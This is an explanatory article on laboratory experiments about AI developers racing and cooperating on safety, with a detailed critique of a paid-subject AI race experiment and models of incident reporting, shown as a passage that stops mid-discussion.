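# Laboratory experiments for testing cooperation among competing AI developers

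## What would a laboratory test of cooperation among AI developers involve?

Economists use laboratory experiments to study how people compete and cooperate under different rules. An experimenter brings strangers into a small artificial market, auction or contest, pays them according to how well they do, changes one rule for some of them and compares how the groups behave. Teesside University's *An empirical study of safe development behaviours*, a project that began in 2023, applied this method to AI developers, the companies that build advanced AI models. The concern is that competition pushes each developer to take less care than they would all choose together.

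A few AI companies compete for a very large prize, and safety work takes time that a rival can use. A proposed rule might help, but nobody can run the industry twice, once with the rule and once without it. Comparing the years before and after the rule would mix its effect with those of new models, new money and new laws. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, pointed out that it is also impractical to rearrange the planets or try out different national unemployment rates, and that astronomy and meteorology grew out of small experiments on motion and heat. The analogy is weaker for economics, since a gas in a flask obeys the same laws as a gas in a cloud, while a person playing for a few dollars may not act like a board of directors.

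These rules are institutions, meaning arrangements that change what rivals know, may do or must pay. Two come up often. Incident reporting means telling rivals, a shared body or a regulator about a safety failure or near miss. The report helps everyone who receives it, but it embarrasses the developer that makes it and may expose that developer to legal costs. Compute disclosure means revealing how much computing power a developer uses or plans to use, chiefly for training, when a model learns from data. This helps rivals estimate how hard a developer is trying to advance, but not how carefully it works.

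### Why safety could be a collective action problem

In most industries, customers, courts and regulators punish companies that sell dangerous products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three worked at OpenAI, argues that AI developers face the same pressures but in weaker form, because buyers cannot judge the safety of a complex model, developers themselves have trouble measuring it, and much of the harm falls on third parties.

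In a race where coming first is worth more than coming second, a developer that cuts its safety spending moves up in the expected ranking and pushes the others down, which gives them a reason to cut too. If they all cut, the expected ranking is roughly what it would have been if none had, but their systems are riskier. This is a collective action problem, or social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would be better off if all cooperated. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of safety investment, which developers can do while still competing on everything else.

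The argument is theoretical rather than experimental. It also depends on a first-mover advantage, which Askell and colleagues concede may be small because latecomers can copy research and learn from the leader's mistakes. They call it an open question whether an AI race would produce the problem at all. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race to the bottom on safety. The answer they find most plausible is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them. If that is right, rules can change the payoffs that create the dilemma.

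### Two developers, two choices

In this example with invented payoffs, developers A and B each choose Safe or Unsafe without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses Safe | 6, 6 | 1, 9 |
| A chooses Unsafe | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

A best reply is the choice that pays a player most, given what the other player does. If B chooses Safe, A earns 9 from Unsafe and 6 from Safe. If B chooses Unsafe, A earns 3 from Unsafe and 1 from Safe. Unsafe is A's best reply either way, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both to choose Unsafe, which earns them 3 each, although they would earn 6 each if both chose Safe. Any game with this pattern is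 a prisoner's dilemma.

With more players, economists usually use the public goods game. Four developers each get 10 tokens and can put any number into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and splits equally among them. Each token in the pot returns half a token to every developer, including the one who gave it. Each developer ends with 20 tokens if all give everything and 10 if nobody gives. If only one developer contributes, giving all 10, that developer ends with 5 and the others with 15. A shared collection of incident reports is somewhat similar, since developers who contribute nothing can still read it.

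A race with a tempting Unsafe option is a prisoner's dilemma only if two Safe players earn more than two Unsafe players. In the one direct experiment so far, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), Unsafe was the better choice in every round, but two Unsafe players earned 2 each in a round and two Safe players only 1. Unsafe was discouraged by private risk, a danger that falls only on the party that takes the risky action. Whether a Safe choice counts as "cooperation" therefore depends on the payoff table.

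Real developers interact more than once, which changes the analysis. Let δ be the probability that another round follows the current one. Suppose both players stay Safe until the other plays Unsafe, and then play Unsafe in every later round. Each can expect a total of 6/(1−δ). A player who switches to Unsafe gets 9 in that round and 3 in every later round, for an expected total of 9 + 3δ/(1−δ). Staying Safe yields at least as much whenever δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.8, the expected total is 30 for staying Safe and 21 for switching.

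Permanent Unsafe play by both remains a Nash equilibrium too, however large δ is. Theory therefore permits both the good outcome and the bad one, and much then turns on what each player expects of the other. Askell and colleagues put this in one inequality. Let p be the probability that A gives to B's cooperating. A should cooperate if

p·a + (1−p)·b > p·c + (1−p)·d,

where a is A's payoff when both cooperate, b when only A does, c when only B does, and d when neither does. Their five factors that favour cooperation are the terms of this inequality: more trust (a higher p), more to gain together (a), less to lose by being let down (b), less to gain by letting the other down (c), and a worse result when both defect (d).

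In the single-round game in the table, no value of p is high enough to make cooperation the better choice. In the repeated game at δ = 0.8, "cooperate" means following the conditional strategy just described, and "defect" means playing Unsafe throughout. The four payoffs are then 30, 13, 21 and 15, and cooperation has the higher expected payoff once p exceeds 2/11, or about 18%.

Institutions can change either the payoffs or what players learn about their rivals. A fine of 4 for every Unsafe choice lowers the Unsafe payoffs from 9 to 5 and from 3 to −1. Safe is then the best reply to either choice, and trust no longer matters. A reporting or disclosure rule with no penalty leaves the payoffs unchanged, so it should have no effect in a single round. In a repeated game, it can work by changing what rivals notice. Suppose that players learn their earnings only at the end, and that an Unsafe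 choice comes to light with probability q. The threat of retaliation then deters Unsafe choices only if q is at least (1−δ)/δ, which is one quarter when δ is 0.8. In this model, a rule that raised q from one in ten to one in two would make lasting cooperation possible where it had not been. Whether people would use the information this way has to be tested by observation.

### Turning the table into an experiment

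A paid-subject experiment puts people into such a game under set rules and pays them according to the results. Vernon Smith set out the theory behind this method, which he called "induced value", in *Experimental economics* (1976), having worked it out in seminars at Purdue University in the 1960s. People prefer more money to less, so an experimenter who ties money to outcomes can decide what those outcomes are worth to them. The 6 and the 9 in the table become tokens that subjects exchange for cash at a known rate, so subjects don't have to care about AI. Smith answered the complaint that this is artificial by arguing that a company share is also a piece of paper whose value comes from the rights it conveys.

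He showed that this control extends to public goods. Suppose an experimenter pays a subject V(y, X) when she keeps y for herself and the group agrees on an amount X of the public good. The experimenter does not need to know her utility of money, U, to set the rate at which she will give up y for more X. That rate is the ratio of V's slope in X to its slope in y, because the slope of U multiplies both and cancels. X can also be something bad, so an experimenter can represent a shared risk (a danger that one party's action imposes on all) by a payment that falls as X rises.

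Smith acknowledged that experimenters can lose control over subjects' motives because subjects find some tasks tiresome, enjoy winning for its own sake, and care about what others earn. Experimenters usually address the last problem by telling each subject only his or her own payoffs. An experiment on disclosure can do this only in part, because what rivals know about each other is under test. Fernández Domingos and Han let each player see the other's accumulated payoff, so envy and a sense of fairness could have influenced choices alongside the incentives.

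Subjects' attitudes to risk are another problem, because U no longer cancels out when they choose between gambles. Roth (1986), in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, described two ways around this. An experimenter can pay in lottery tickets for one fixed prize, so that a subject with 70 of 100 tickets has a 70% chance of winning it. Because there are only two possible outcomes, the subject's attitude to risk doesn't affect their choices. The experimenter can instead measure each subject's attitude to risk, as Fernández Domingos and Han did by having people choose among gambles before the race began.

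The experimenter compares treatments, which are versions of the rules that differ in a known way. For example, two treatments could use the same race, with a duty to report accidents in only one of them. Subjects are assigned to treatments at random, so only chance determines how bold and timid people are divided between them. If the results differ by more than chance can explain, the experimenter can attribute the difference to the rule.

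The experiment fails if subjects misunderstand the rules, so most experimenters test comprehension first. Fernández Domingos and Han allowed five attempts and excluded anyone who still failed. Economists also have a norm against deceiving subjects, because people who suspect a trick stop responding to the stated payoffs. Under this norm, an experimenter studying incident reporting may not give players false accident reports, but can let players send false reports to each other if the rules allow it and everyone knows that they do.

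Experimenters also have to decide how to word the instructions. Neutral instructions offer "option A" and "option B", while framed instructions give the choice a setting. In the AI race experiment, for example, each subject played a company developing a technology and chose between options labelled Safe and Unsafe. Neutral wording keeps out subjects' opinions of technology companies. It also lowers the risk that subjects do what they think the experimenter wants, such as avoiding the Unsafe option because they don't want to be seen choosing it. Framing lets those attitudes in, which is a drawback when studying the incentives alone but useful when studying how people think about AI.

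Subjects used to be students at screened-off computers. Many experimenters now recruit online through platforms such as Prolific, which Fernández Domingos and Han used. This reaches a wider range of people, but a player can close the browser halfway through and leave a partner without an opponent.

Finally, the analysis should count each independent group, meaning a set of subjects who interact only with one another, as one observation. Counting every decision separately would overstate the evidence, because players react to each other. The main statistical analysis of the AI race experiment covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people and clustered its standard errors by pair, of which there were 172. If developers race in groups of four, 400 subjects make 100 observations, but if twenty subjects all read the same incident board, they make only one. Institutions that connect a whole industry are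 therefore expensive to test properly, because each observation requires many subjects.

### Testing a theory, comparing rules, forecasting an industry

Teesside University's project aims to validate theoretical predictions, inform more realistic models, and study the effects of sanctions, rewards and safety agreements. Roth sorted experiments into "Speaking to Theorists", "Searching for Facts" and "Whispering into the Ears of Princes", and remarked that most combine more than one of these aims. For rules on AI developers, it helps to use a slightly different division and distinguish between testing a theory, comparing two rules, and forecasting what an industry will do.

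Roth's own bargaining experiments are a good example of theory testing. Two people bargained over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each could win only his or her own prize, and the prizes could differ in size. John Nash's theory of bargaining and a family of related theories predict an even split of the tickets, whether or not the players know each other's prizes. Players did split the tickets evenly when each knew only his or her own prize. When both knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, agreements clustered around the even split and a split that gave each player the same expected winnings. A later experiment with prizes of $20 and $5 had eight treatments, which varied what each player knew and whether that was common knowledge. Bargaining broke down most often, in 33% of cases, when the $5 player knew both prizes but did not know that the $20 player lacked this information.

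These experiments were about bargaining, not AI, but information that was irrelevant in theory changed their results. That is a reason to be wary of predicting the effects of disclosure from theory alone, though it does not show whether a regulator should require disclosure.

An experiment that tests a theory does not have to resemble the industry. When critics called experiments unrealistic, Smith asked whether the missing feature appeared in the theory being tested. If it did not, the criticism applied equally to the theory. Schram (2005) likewise held in *Artificiality* that external validity, the degree to which a result holds for other people, stakes and settings, matters less for testing theories than for finding regularities. This defence is fair, but it covers only theory tests. A theory of two-company races can pass every laboratory test and still leave out investors, governments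 and a third company. It may also fail to predict which of two rules would work better. In the repeated game above, lasting cooperation and permanent Unsafe play are both equilibria, so either outcome of a new rule would be consistent with the theory.

Comparing rules is a more modest aim, and often a more useful one for policy. Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that most experiments are meant to find the direction of an effect, not its size. Economists who tested auction designs for the American sale of radio spectrum expected the general patterns of behaviour from the laboratory to reappear in the real sale, but not the magnitudes.

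Suppose the outcome is Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ), where Y might be the share of Safe choices, X₁ the rule, and the other X's everything else, such as the stakes, the number of rivals and who leads. For the size of the rule's effect to carry over from the laboratory to industry, its contribution has to be separable from the other variables, and Y has to be linear in X₁. For the direction to carry over, Y need only move one way as X₁ rises, and the other differences between the two settings must not reverse the effect.

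The second set of conditions is much weaker, but it can still fail to hold. Suppose compute disclosure calms rivals who learn they are level but alarms one who learns it is far behind. Disclosure would then help in an experiment where everyone starts level, but the same rule might hurt in an industry with a clear leader. A successful comparison also does not confirm the theory that suggested the rule. Subjects required to report might play Safe because they dislike being watched rather than because they fear retaliation.

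Forecasting is the most demanding goal because it requires predicting the level of cooperation as well as the direction of change. If a reporting rule raised Safe choices from 40% to 60% among paid subjects, nobody could infer that developers had started at 40% or would move by 20 points. Forecasts can also be right without any understanding of developers' behavior. Someone who assumes that developers will do next year what they did last year may forecast accurately until a new rule is introduced, which is when the forecast is needed.

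To test a theory, Fernández Domingos and Han varied the maximum private risk, held the competition fixed and included no institution. Their experiment therefore provides evidence about how people behave in a race, but it does not compare rules for governing one.

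## What did the first AI race experiment find?

Fernández Domingos and Han released their results in July 2026. No earlier AI race experiment with paid subjects is known, though one may exist. They asked whether people's choices in such a race depend on the danger of cutting corners, their own taste for risk, or their rival's actions. They conclude in their title that falling behind drives unsafe development, but their data support this only weakly. The data better support a simpler answer, that people tend to follow a rival's Unsafe move with an Unsafe move of their own.

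### The rules of the race

Subjects received £2 for about 20 minutes' work and could earn a bonus of up to £5. After they completed a short gambling task, the software paired each with an anonymous competitor. In every round, the two players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved a player 1.5 steps. Each choice also earned the player experimental units, worth £2 per 100.

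| Units a player earns in one round | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Choosing Unsafe earned 1.4 units more than choosing Safe, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which makes nine rounds on average. The instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten, which Fernández Domingos and Han noticed only when they analysed the data. The player who had taken more steps by the end won a prize of 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

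Choosing Unsafe also carried a private risk of a setback, which wiped out everything a player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three of nine rounds under the 60% maximum had a 20% chance of losing everything. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so those who lost the race kept their round earnings however often they had chosen Unsafe.

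Every player moved one step each round, plus half a step for each Unsafe choice, so whoever chose Unsafe more often won. One extra Unsafe choice was enough to win the 100 units, while the round payoffs over nine rounds added up to at most about 22. Decisiveness, meaning how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning, was therefore as high as possible in this race.

### Higher risk, much the same behaviour

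Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time, and 27 failed the comprehension test. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In May 2024, before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their predictions, a practice that stops researchers from fitting a hypothesis to a result they have already seen. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's choices among the gambles to predict how often those people chose Unsafe.

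Neither prediction held. From the second round on, subjects chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time at 60% and 56.4% of the time at 90%. Subjects who picked riskier gambles chose Unsafe slightly less often, but the relation was too weak to distinguish from zero.

Raising the risk from 60% to 90% could have had a small effect that the experiment missed, but a large effect is unlikely. Given how much subjects differed from one another, the results are compatible with a true difference of roughly six percentage points in either direction, or somewhat more if partners influenced each other.

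Fernández Domingos and Han then added the 10% treatment, in which people chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This was about eight percentage points more than at 60% and 90%, as one would expect. The caption to their main results chart states the reverse, but the treatment averages and the negative regression coefficients for the two higher levels both show that Unsafe play was more common at 10%.

That drop is barely significant in a comparison of individuals' averages (p = 0.049 against either of the higher levels), and this test counts the two members of a pair as separate observations. The difference is not significant in the regressions, which account for pairing.

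The treatments also ran at different times. Fernández Domingos and Han list June and July 2024 for the 60% level, August and October 2024 for the 90% level, and November 2024 and July 2025 for the 10% level. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed subjects at 10%, 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. Over a quarter of the recruits in the 10% treatment timed out before finishing, compared with about one in eight at 60%. The experiment did not randomly assign subjects to risk levels, so the comparison lacks the main safeguard of a laboratory experiment. The regressions adjust for nationality, age and sex, but not for whatever else changed over the thirteen months.

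### Why did 90% deter people no more than 60%?

The experiment is based on a formal model that gives a strong reason to expect a difference. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) describes a race that lasts W rounds. Developers split a market worth b in each round. Safe developers pay c to take precautions, while Unsafe developers work s times as fast. Whoever finishes first wins a large prize B. A developer that is always Unsafe loses everything with probability p.

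Suppose the prize is so large and so near that the round-by-round market hardly matters. Two Safe developers finish together after W rounds and share B, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two Unsafe developers also share B, but they finish in W/s rounds and keep their half only with probability 1 − p, so each earns (1−p)·sB/(2W) per round. Developers as a group are therefore better off Safe when

p > 1 − 1/s.

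They may still not choose Safe. To find out what they would do, Han and colleagues used evolutionary game theory, in which simulated players now and then copy others who earn more. Of two strategies, the likelier to take over is the one that earns more against an even mix of both. A Safe developer earns B/(2W) against another Safe one and next to nothing against an Unsafe one, which gets to the prize first. An Unsafe developer earns (1−p)·sB/W against a Safe one and half of that against another Unsafe one. Safe comes out ahead only when

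p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, a speed the experiment also used, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, developers do better if all are Unsafe, and all end up Unsafe. Above 78%, they do better if all are Safe, and Safe play spreads on its own. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, where developers would be better off Safe but drift towards Unsafe. Regulating unsafe behaviour raises their welfare only in this zone. The levels of 10%, 60% and 90% fall one in each zone, so the model predicts that Unsafe play will drop sharply somewhere between 60% and 90%.

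The model's policy implications change when the prize is far off and the round-by-round market matters most. With b = 4, c = 1 and no monitoring, developers as a group are better off playing Safe only when the risk exceeds 50%, but a strategy of starting Safe and then copying the rival can compete with constant Unsafe play from 25%. Han and colleagues conclude that policy should encourage risk-taking between such thresholds. They measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to customers and bystanders, the harm that most worries people about AI.

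Fernández Domingos and Han kept the model's speeds and round payoffs but changed the effect of speed. In the model, two Unsafe developers reach the prize sooner than two Safe ones. In the experiment, they play as many rounds as two Safe developers, and speed only determines who is ahead when the race stops, which changes the incentives considerably. The figures below are calculated from the rules for a nine-round race and are not experimental results.

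| Expected units for a player over nine rounds | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe, against the same | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, against the same | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always Safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always Unsafe, against a rival who is always Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe once, then Unsafe, against a rival who is always Unsafe | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

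Two Safe players earn 9 units each from the rounds and 50 each from the shared prize, for a total of 59. Two Unsafe players earn 18 and 50, for a total of 68, but each risks losing it all, with a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. When the maximum risk is 10%, two Unsafe players expect 61.2 units each, slightly more than two Safe players, so there is no social dilemma. The dilemma begins when the maximum risk exceeds about 13% (1 − 59/68), rather than the model's 33%. Unsafe play in the 10% treatment is therefore not a failure to cooperate, and the treatment does not test how people behave in a low-risk dilemma.

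The third row of the table is more relevant to the failed prediction. A player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who is always Safe earns 8 units from the Safe rounds, 2.4 from the Unsafe one and the whole prize of 100, with a risk of only one ninth of the maximum. The expected payoff is 103 units when the maximum is 60% and 99 when it is 90%, both far more than the 59 units from staying Safe. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% barely reduces the incentive to get half a step ahead, so it is not surprising that behaviour barely changed.

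This explanation is incomplete because the risk from choosing Unsafe repeatedly did rise steeply. A winner who had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time had about a 34% chance of losing everything at the 60% level and about a 51% chance at the 90% level. People weighing the whole race should have chosen Unsafe less often at 90%. Participants may have thought about one round at a time, or expected their rivals to leave them no choice.

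### Answering the rival's last move

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns by estimating how the probability of choosing Unsafe in a given round depended on the previous round and on the state of the race. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they chose it after seeing how people had behaved, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a real pattern.

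The rival's last move was the strongest predictor of a player's next move. In the simplest regression that included all the previous-round variables, an Unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.4. The result held in every version of the regression. A player's own last move had almost no association with the next one. Players who opened with Unsafe also chose it somewhat more often later, though that association was weaker in regressions that accounted for the previous round.

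The regression that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered gives different results for the same decisions. Its strongest predictor is the player's own last move, and players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. The coefficient for the rival's last move is less than half as large as in the closest main regression and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). The two analyses disagree on the importance of a player's own last move, although Fernández Domingos and Han describe them as agreeing.

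The difference probably lies in how each regression treats pairs. The registered version gives every pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, so the coefficient on the rival's last move reflects only changes within a pair. The main version has no such baseline, so its coefficient also reflects lasting differences between pairs. Players were paired at random, so pairs are unlikely to have differed at the outset by much more than chance would produce, and partners who ended up alike probably became so by reacting to each other. The broad finding therefore still holds, but it is less certain whether people reacted to the last move in particular or to several rounds of accumulated experience. The coefficients don't measure cause and effect in either case, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, because each move depends on the whole history before it.

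Most of the variation in players' choices remains unexplained. The fullest regression scores 0.04 on a measure of fit where 0.2 to 0.4 counts as excellent. Fernández Domingos and Han reply that repeated yes-or-no choices by individuals are always noisy. This is fair, but that noise also means that no one could predict a particular player's next move with much confidence from the rival's last one.

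### Does falling behind make people less careful?

In the raw data, people who were behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than people who were ahead. The regressions should show whether this pattern holds after controlling for recent moves. They measure race position as a player's steps minus the rival's, so the claim in the paper's title requires a negative coefficient on position, meaning that players choose Unsafe less often the further ahead they are.

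In the version that only adds race position to the other variables, its coefficient is positive but weak (0.106), meaning that people who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often. The negative coefficient appears only in the version that lets the effect of race position vary with what both players did in the previous round. The effect then has four values, which readers can calculate by adding the published coefficients.

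| Previous round | Effect of being one step further ahead | The same, allowing for the player's first move |
|---|---|---|
| Both Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Both Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

Only the −0.296 coefficient supports the paper's title at the conventional level of significance, and only barely (p = 0.048). Without the adjustment for the first move, the corresponding p-value is 0.113. The coefficient also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe, which they did in a minority of rounds. When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with more Unsafe play. The statistical evidence for this change of sign (p = 0.011) is stronger than the evidence for the negative coefficient itself.

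The rules also make race position hard to separate from the rival's behaviour. A player can fall behind only if the rival chooses Unsafe more often, and a player one full step behind has chosen it exactly two fewer times than the rival. These data therefore can't distinguish players who try to catch up because they fear losing from players who retaliate for the rival's earlier Unsafe moves. Players who are ahead got there by choosing Unsafe, so if some people simply prefer that option, they will both lead and keep choosing it.

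An experimenter could separate these explanations by randomly giving some players a head start, much as Kassab and Xie (2025) vary subjects' starting positions in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*. Fernández Domingos and Han started all players at the same position. They found some evidence that trailing players take more risks in one particular situation, but no good evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development in general.

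### Four strategies and a noisy population

To explain the pattern, Fernández Domingos and Han built a new evolutionary model with four strategies. Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe came from the earlier model. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then copies the rival's previous move. The researchers added Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies in the same way, because many subjects opened with Unsafe and then responded to what their rival did.

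The model has a population of 100 simulated players who race each other and sometimes imitate. A player who earns f₁ copies another who earns f₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))).

β measures how strongly earnings influence whom players copy. At β = 2, a player almost always copies someone who earns three units more. At β = 0.01, a gap of 50 units raises the probability of copying from 50% to only 62%. Players also occasionally switch to a random strategy.

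In the model, when imitation depends strongly on earnings, Always Unsafe dominates the population at the 10% level, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. Players who start Safe and copy each other stay Safe, so the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90%. This is its boldest prediction, but Unsafe play in that treatment was actually 56%.

Fernández Domingos and Han match the data well by setting the noise high, with β = 0.01 and a 5% rate of random switching. The fitted model reproduces the higher level of Unsafe play at 10% risk and the small difference between 60% and 90%. But a population spread evenly over the four strategies would choose Unsafe in exactly half of all decisions in a nine-round race, whatever the risk. (Always Safe contributes 0%, Always Unsafe 100%, and the two copying strategies average a third and two thirds.) Much of the fit therefore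 comes from noise moving the population toward an even mixture, which is already close to the observed 56% to 64%, and the payoffs change the result only slightly. The fit is also a weak test because the model has only three treatment medians to match and its strategies come from the same data.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% treatment because the revised model implied a clearer contrast at low risk, and the average moved in the direction they expected. This result gives the model some support, but almost any theory in which danger deters people would have implied the same. Also, none of the model's four strategies depends on who is ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han describe the copying strategies as rough stand-ins for players who respond to race position, but a model that leaves out race position cannot show that it matters.

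They also worked out the Nash equilibria among the four strategies. At 10% and 60%, players in equilibrium start with Unsafe and keep choosing it against each other. At 90%, the only equilibrium is for both players to be Conditionally Safe, so neither ever chooses Unsafe. Always Safe is never an equilibrium, because a rival can choose Unsafe once at the start, stay half a step ahead and win with almost no risk.

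If players could choose only between Always Safe and Always Unsafe, mutual safety would be an equilibrium at both 60% and 90%, because a player who deviated would have to play Unsafe in every round and would earn 48.6 units at 60% or 12.2 at 90%, instead of 59. That equilibrium disappears if players can choose Unsafe in just one round. The equilibrium at 90% also depends on which strategies Fernández Domingos and Han allow. Subjects were free to play Safe for a while and then switch to Unsafe against a rival who had always played Safe, but none of the four allowed strategies does this.

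A player can beat a Conditionally Safe rival by choosing Safe for four rounds and Unsafe from the fifth until the race stops. The rival copies each choice one round late, so the player always finishes half a step ahead. Averaged over the possible lengths of the race, the switch earns about 81 units at the 60% level and about 64 at the 90% level, against 59 for staying Safe. These figures are also calculated from the rules. Conditionally Safe is therefore not an equilibrium of the game people played, at 90% or at either of the lower levels.

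Mutual Always Unsafe is closer to an equilibrium, but it is not an exact one either. A player can avoid the risk by choosing Safe once and deliberately losing. Over nine rounds against a constantly Unsafe rival, that pays 16.6 units, compared with 61.2 for staying level at 10% risk and 27.2 at 60%. But round earnings accumulate in a long race, and a player who stays level may lose them all. By the same calculation, one Safe move becomes the better choice from about the 14th round at 60%, which roughly one race in eight reaches, and only after more than 200 rounds at 10%. At 90%, deliberately losing already pays more over nine rounds than the 6.8 units from matching the rival. Fernández Domingos and Han do not solve the game for every possible strategy, so their 90% treatment has no theoretical benchmark, and frequent Unsafe play in it does not show that subjects missed a safe equilibrium.

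### What the experiment left out

Every treatment had two rivals and a prize. Without a lone developer for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much came from the extra 1.4 units that Unsafe paid each round anyway. Fernández Domingos and Han list this as a limitation but still conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure.

The risk was also entirely private. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts defend this choice in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, the research agenda behind the earlier model, by comparing AI with climate change. They argue that everyone suffers from a failure to cut emissions, whereas the winner of an AI race gains an advantage over the others and the risk is more individual. This reasonably describes a product failure that ruins the company responsible. It does not fit accidents that give rivals a common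 interest in safety, such as one that harms the public or leads to strict rules for the whole industry.

Han and colleagues examined shared risk in their formal model by letting a disaster destroy part or all of a Safe rival's payoff too. When the prize is near, this does not change the thresholds of 33% and 78%, because a Safe developer racing an Unsafe one has already lost the prize and has almost nothing left to lose. The result depends on the harm never exceeding what a player has earned in the game, so it offers little evidence about disasters that do more harm than that. No subject in the experiment faced a shared risk, so the experiment did not test this result.

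In the model, developers with more rivals choose Unsafe at higher levels of risk. With N developers and a near prize, the upper threshold becomes 1 − 1/(N·H·s), where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. At s = 1.5, it rises from 78% for two developers to 92% for four and 94% for five, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one Unsafe developer, which then wins. A 90% risk would therefore keep two developers Safe but not four. An experiment with pairs of subjects cannot test whether people behave this way, or whether someone with three rivals copies the most reckless one or the majority.

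Subjects could not communicate either. They saw each other's moves but could not propose that both stay Safe, promise to do so or explain that an Unsafe move had been a mistake.

None of the treatments included an institution either, and the experiment had no detection or penalties for unsafe behavior. The research agenda had suggested some institutions, including treaty inspections and a shared pool of AI knowledge from which violators could be excluded. It also described penalties that rivals could impose on each other without a central body, such as refusing to share knowledge with unsafe teams. The formal model has a simple form of monitoring, in which an Unsafe developer that is caught earns nothing in that round. When the prize is near, this doesn't change the thresholds, because one round's income is trivial compared with the prize.

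Fernández Domingos and Han suggest transparency, monitoring and credible commitments as ways to stop Unsafe play from spreading. Their experiment did not compare levels of transparency, however, because every subject in every treatment automatically saw the rival's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. With this full disclosure, people chose Unsafe more than half the time, and they were most likely to do so when their rival had just done it.

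## Would rival developers report incidents to one another?

A developer whose model causes an accident, or nearly does, often knows about it first and can keep quiet. Subjects in the AI race experiment did not have that option. The evidence on whether rivals keep quiet comes from experiments in which students traded business ideas or chose between abstract payoffs, from formal models of computer security, and from a survey of managers who exchange security warnings as part of their jobs.

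### What a developer weighs

Reporting has a cost, C, because customers may leave and people whom the accident harmed may use the report in court. It can also cost the developer part of its lead, L, because rivals who learn from the accident lose no time to one of their own. In return, a rival may later send back a report worth R, which happens with probability π. Silence is risky too. With probability q, the incident comes out anyway and does damage D, which is larger than C because the developer also has to explain why it said nothing. If an incident does no further damage once the developer has reported it, reporting is the better choice when

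πR + qD > C + L.

Which terms matter depends on who receives the report. A rival can withhold its own reports from a developer that doesn't share, so the expected return πR counts. A shared body that sends every report to every member gives a developer the same reports whether or not it contributes, so πR drops out. A regulator that keeps reports confidential protects the developer's lead but sends nothing back, so the only remaining reason to report is fear of discovery. In this example with invented numbers, C is 10, L is 2, π is 40%, R is 8 and D is 20.

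| Who receives the report | What changes | Reporting pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A rival | Nothing | 44% |
| A shared body, anonymously; all members read every report | C falls to 4, no πR | 30% |
| A shared body, anonymously; only members who report can read | C falls to 4 | 14% |
| A regulator, confidentially | No L, no πR | 50% |
| A regulator that doubles the damage from hiding an incident | No L, no πR, D rises to 40 | 25% |

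Other numbers would put the rows in a different order. The thresholds in the second and third rows are low in large part because reports are anonymous. Anonymity is hard to provide in an industry of a few large companies, where readers may guess whose model had the accident. If they can guess, C goes back to 10 and those two thresholds rise to 60% and 44%.

### Sharing with a rival who can share back

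In *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information*, Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung (2019) studied the expected return by paying 100 students at the University of Texas at Dallas to play competing fund managers. The first manager starts with an investment idea and either shares or conceals it. If the first manager shares, the rival has a 50% or 90% chance of finding a new idea, depending on the treatment. A rival who finds one faces the same choice. The match ends when someone conceals an idea or fails to find one.

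Each idea lowers a manager's costs by a quarter. In five eighths of the market, a manager has no competitor and profits from every idea, even if the rival has it too. In the other three eighths, only the manager with more ideas earns anything. A manager who conceals the first idea therefore earns 100 units. One who shares it earns 62.5 if the rival shares nothing in return, but each manager's earnings can approach 250 if they keep exchanging new ideas.

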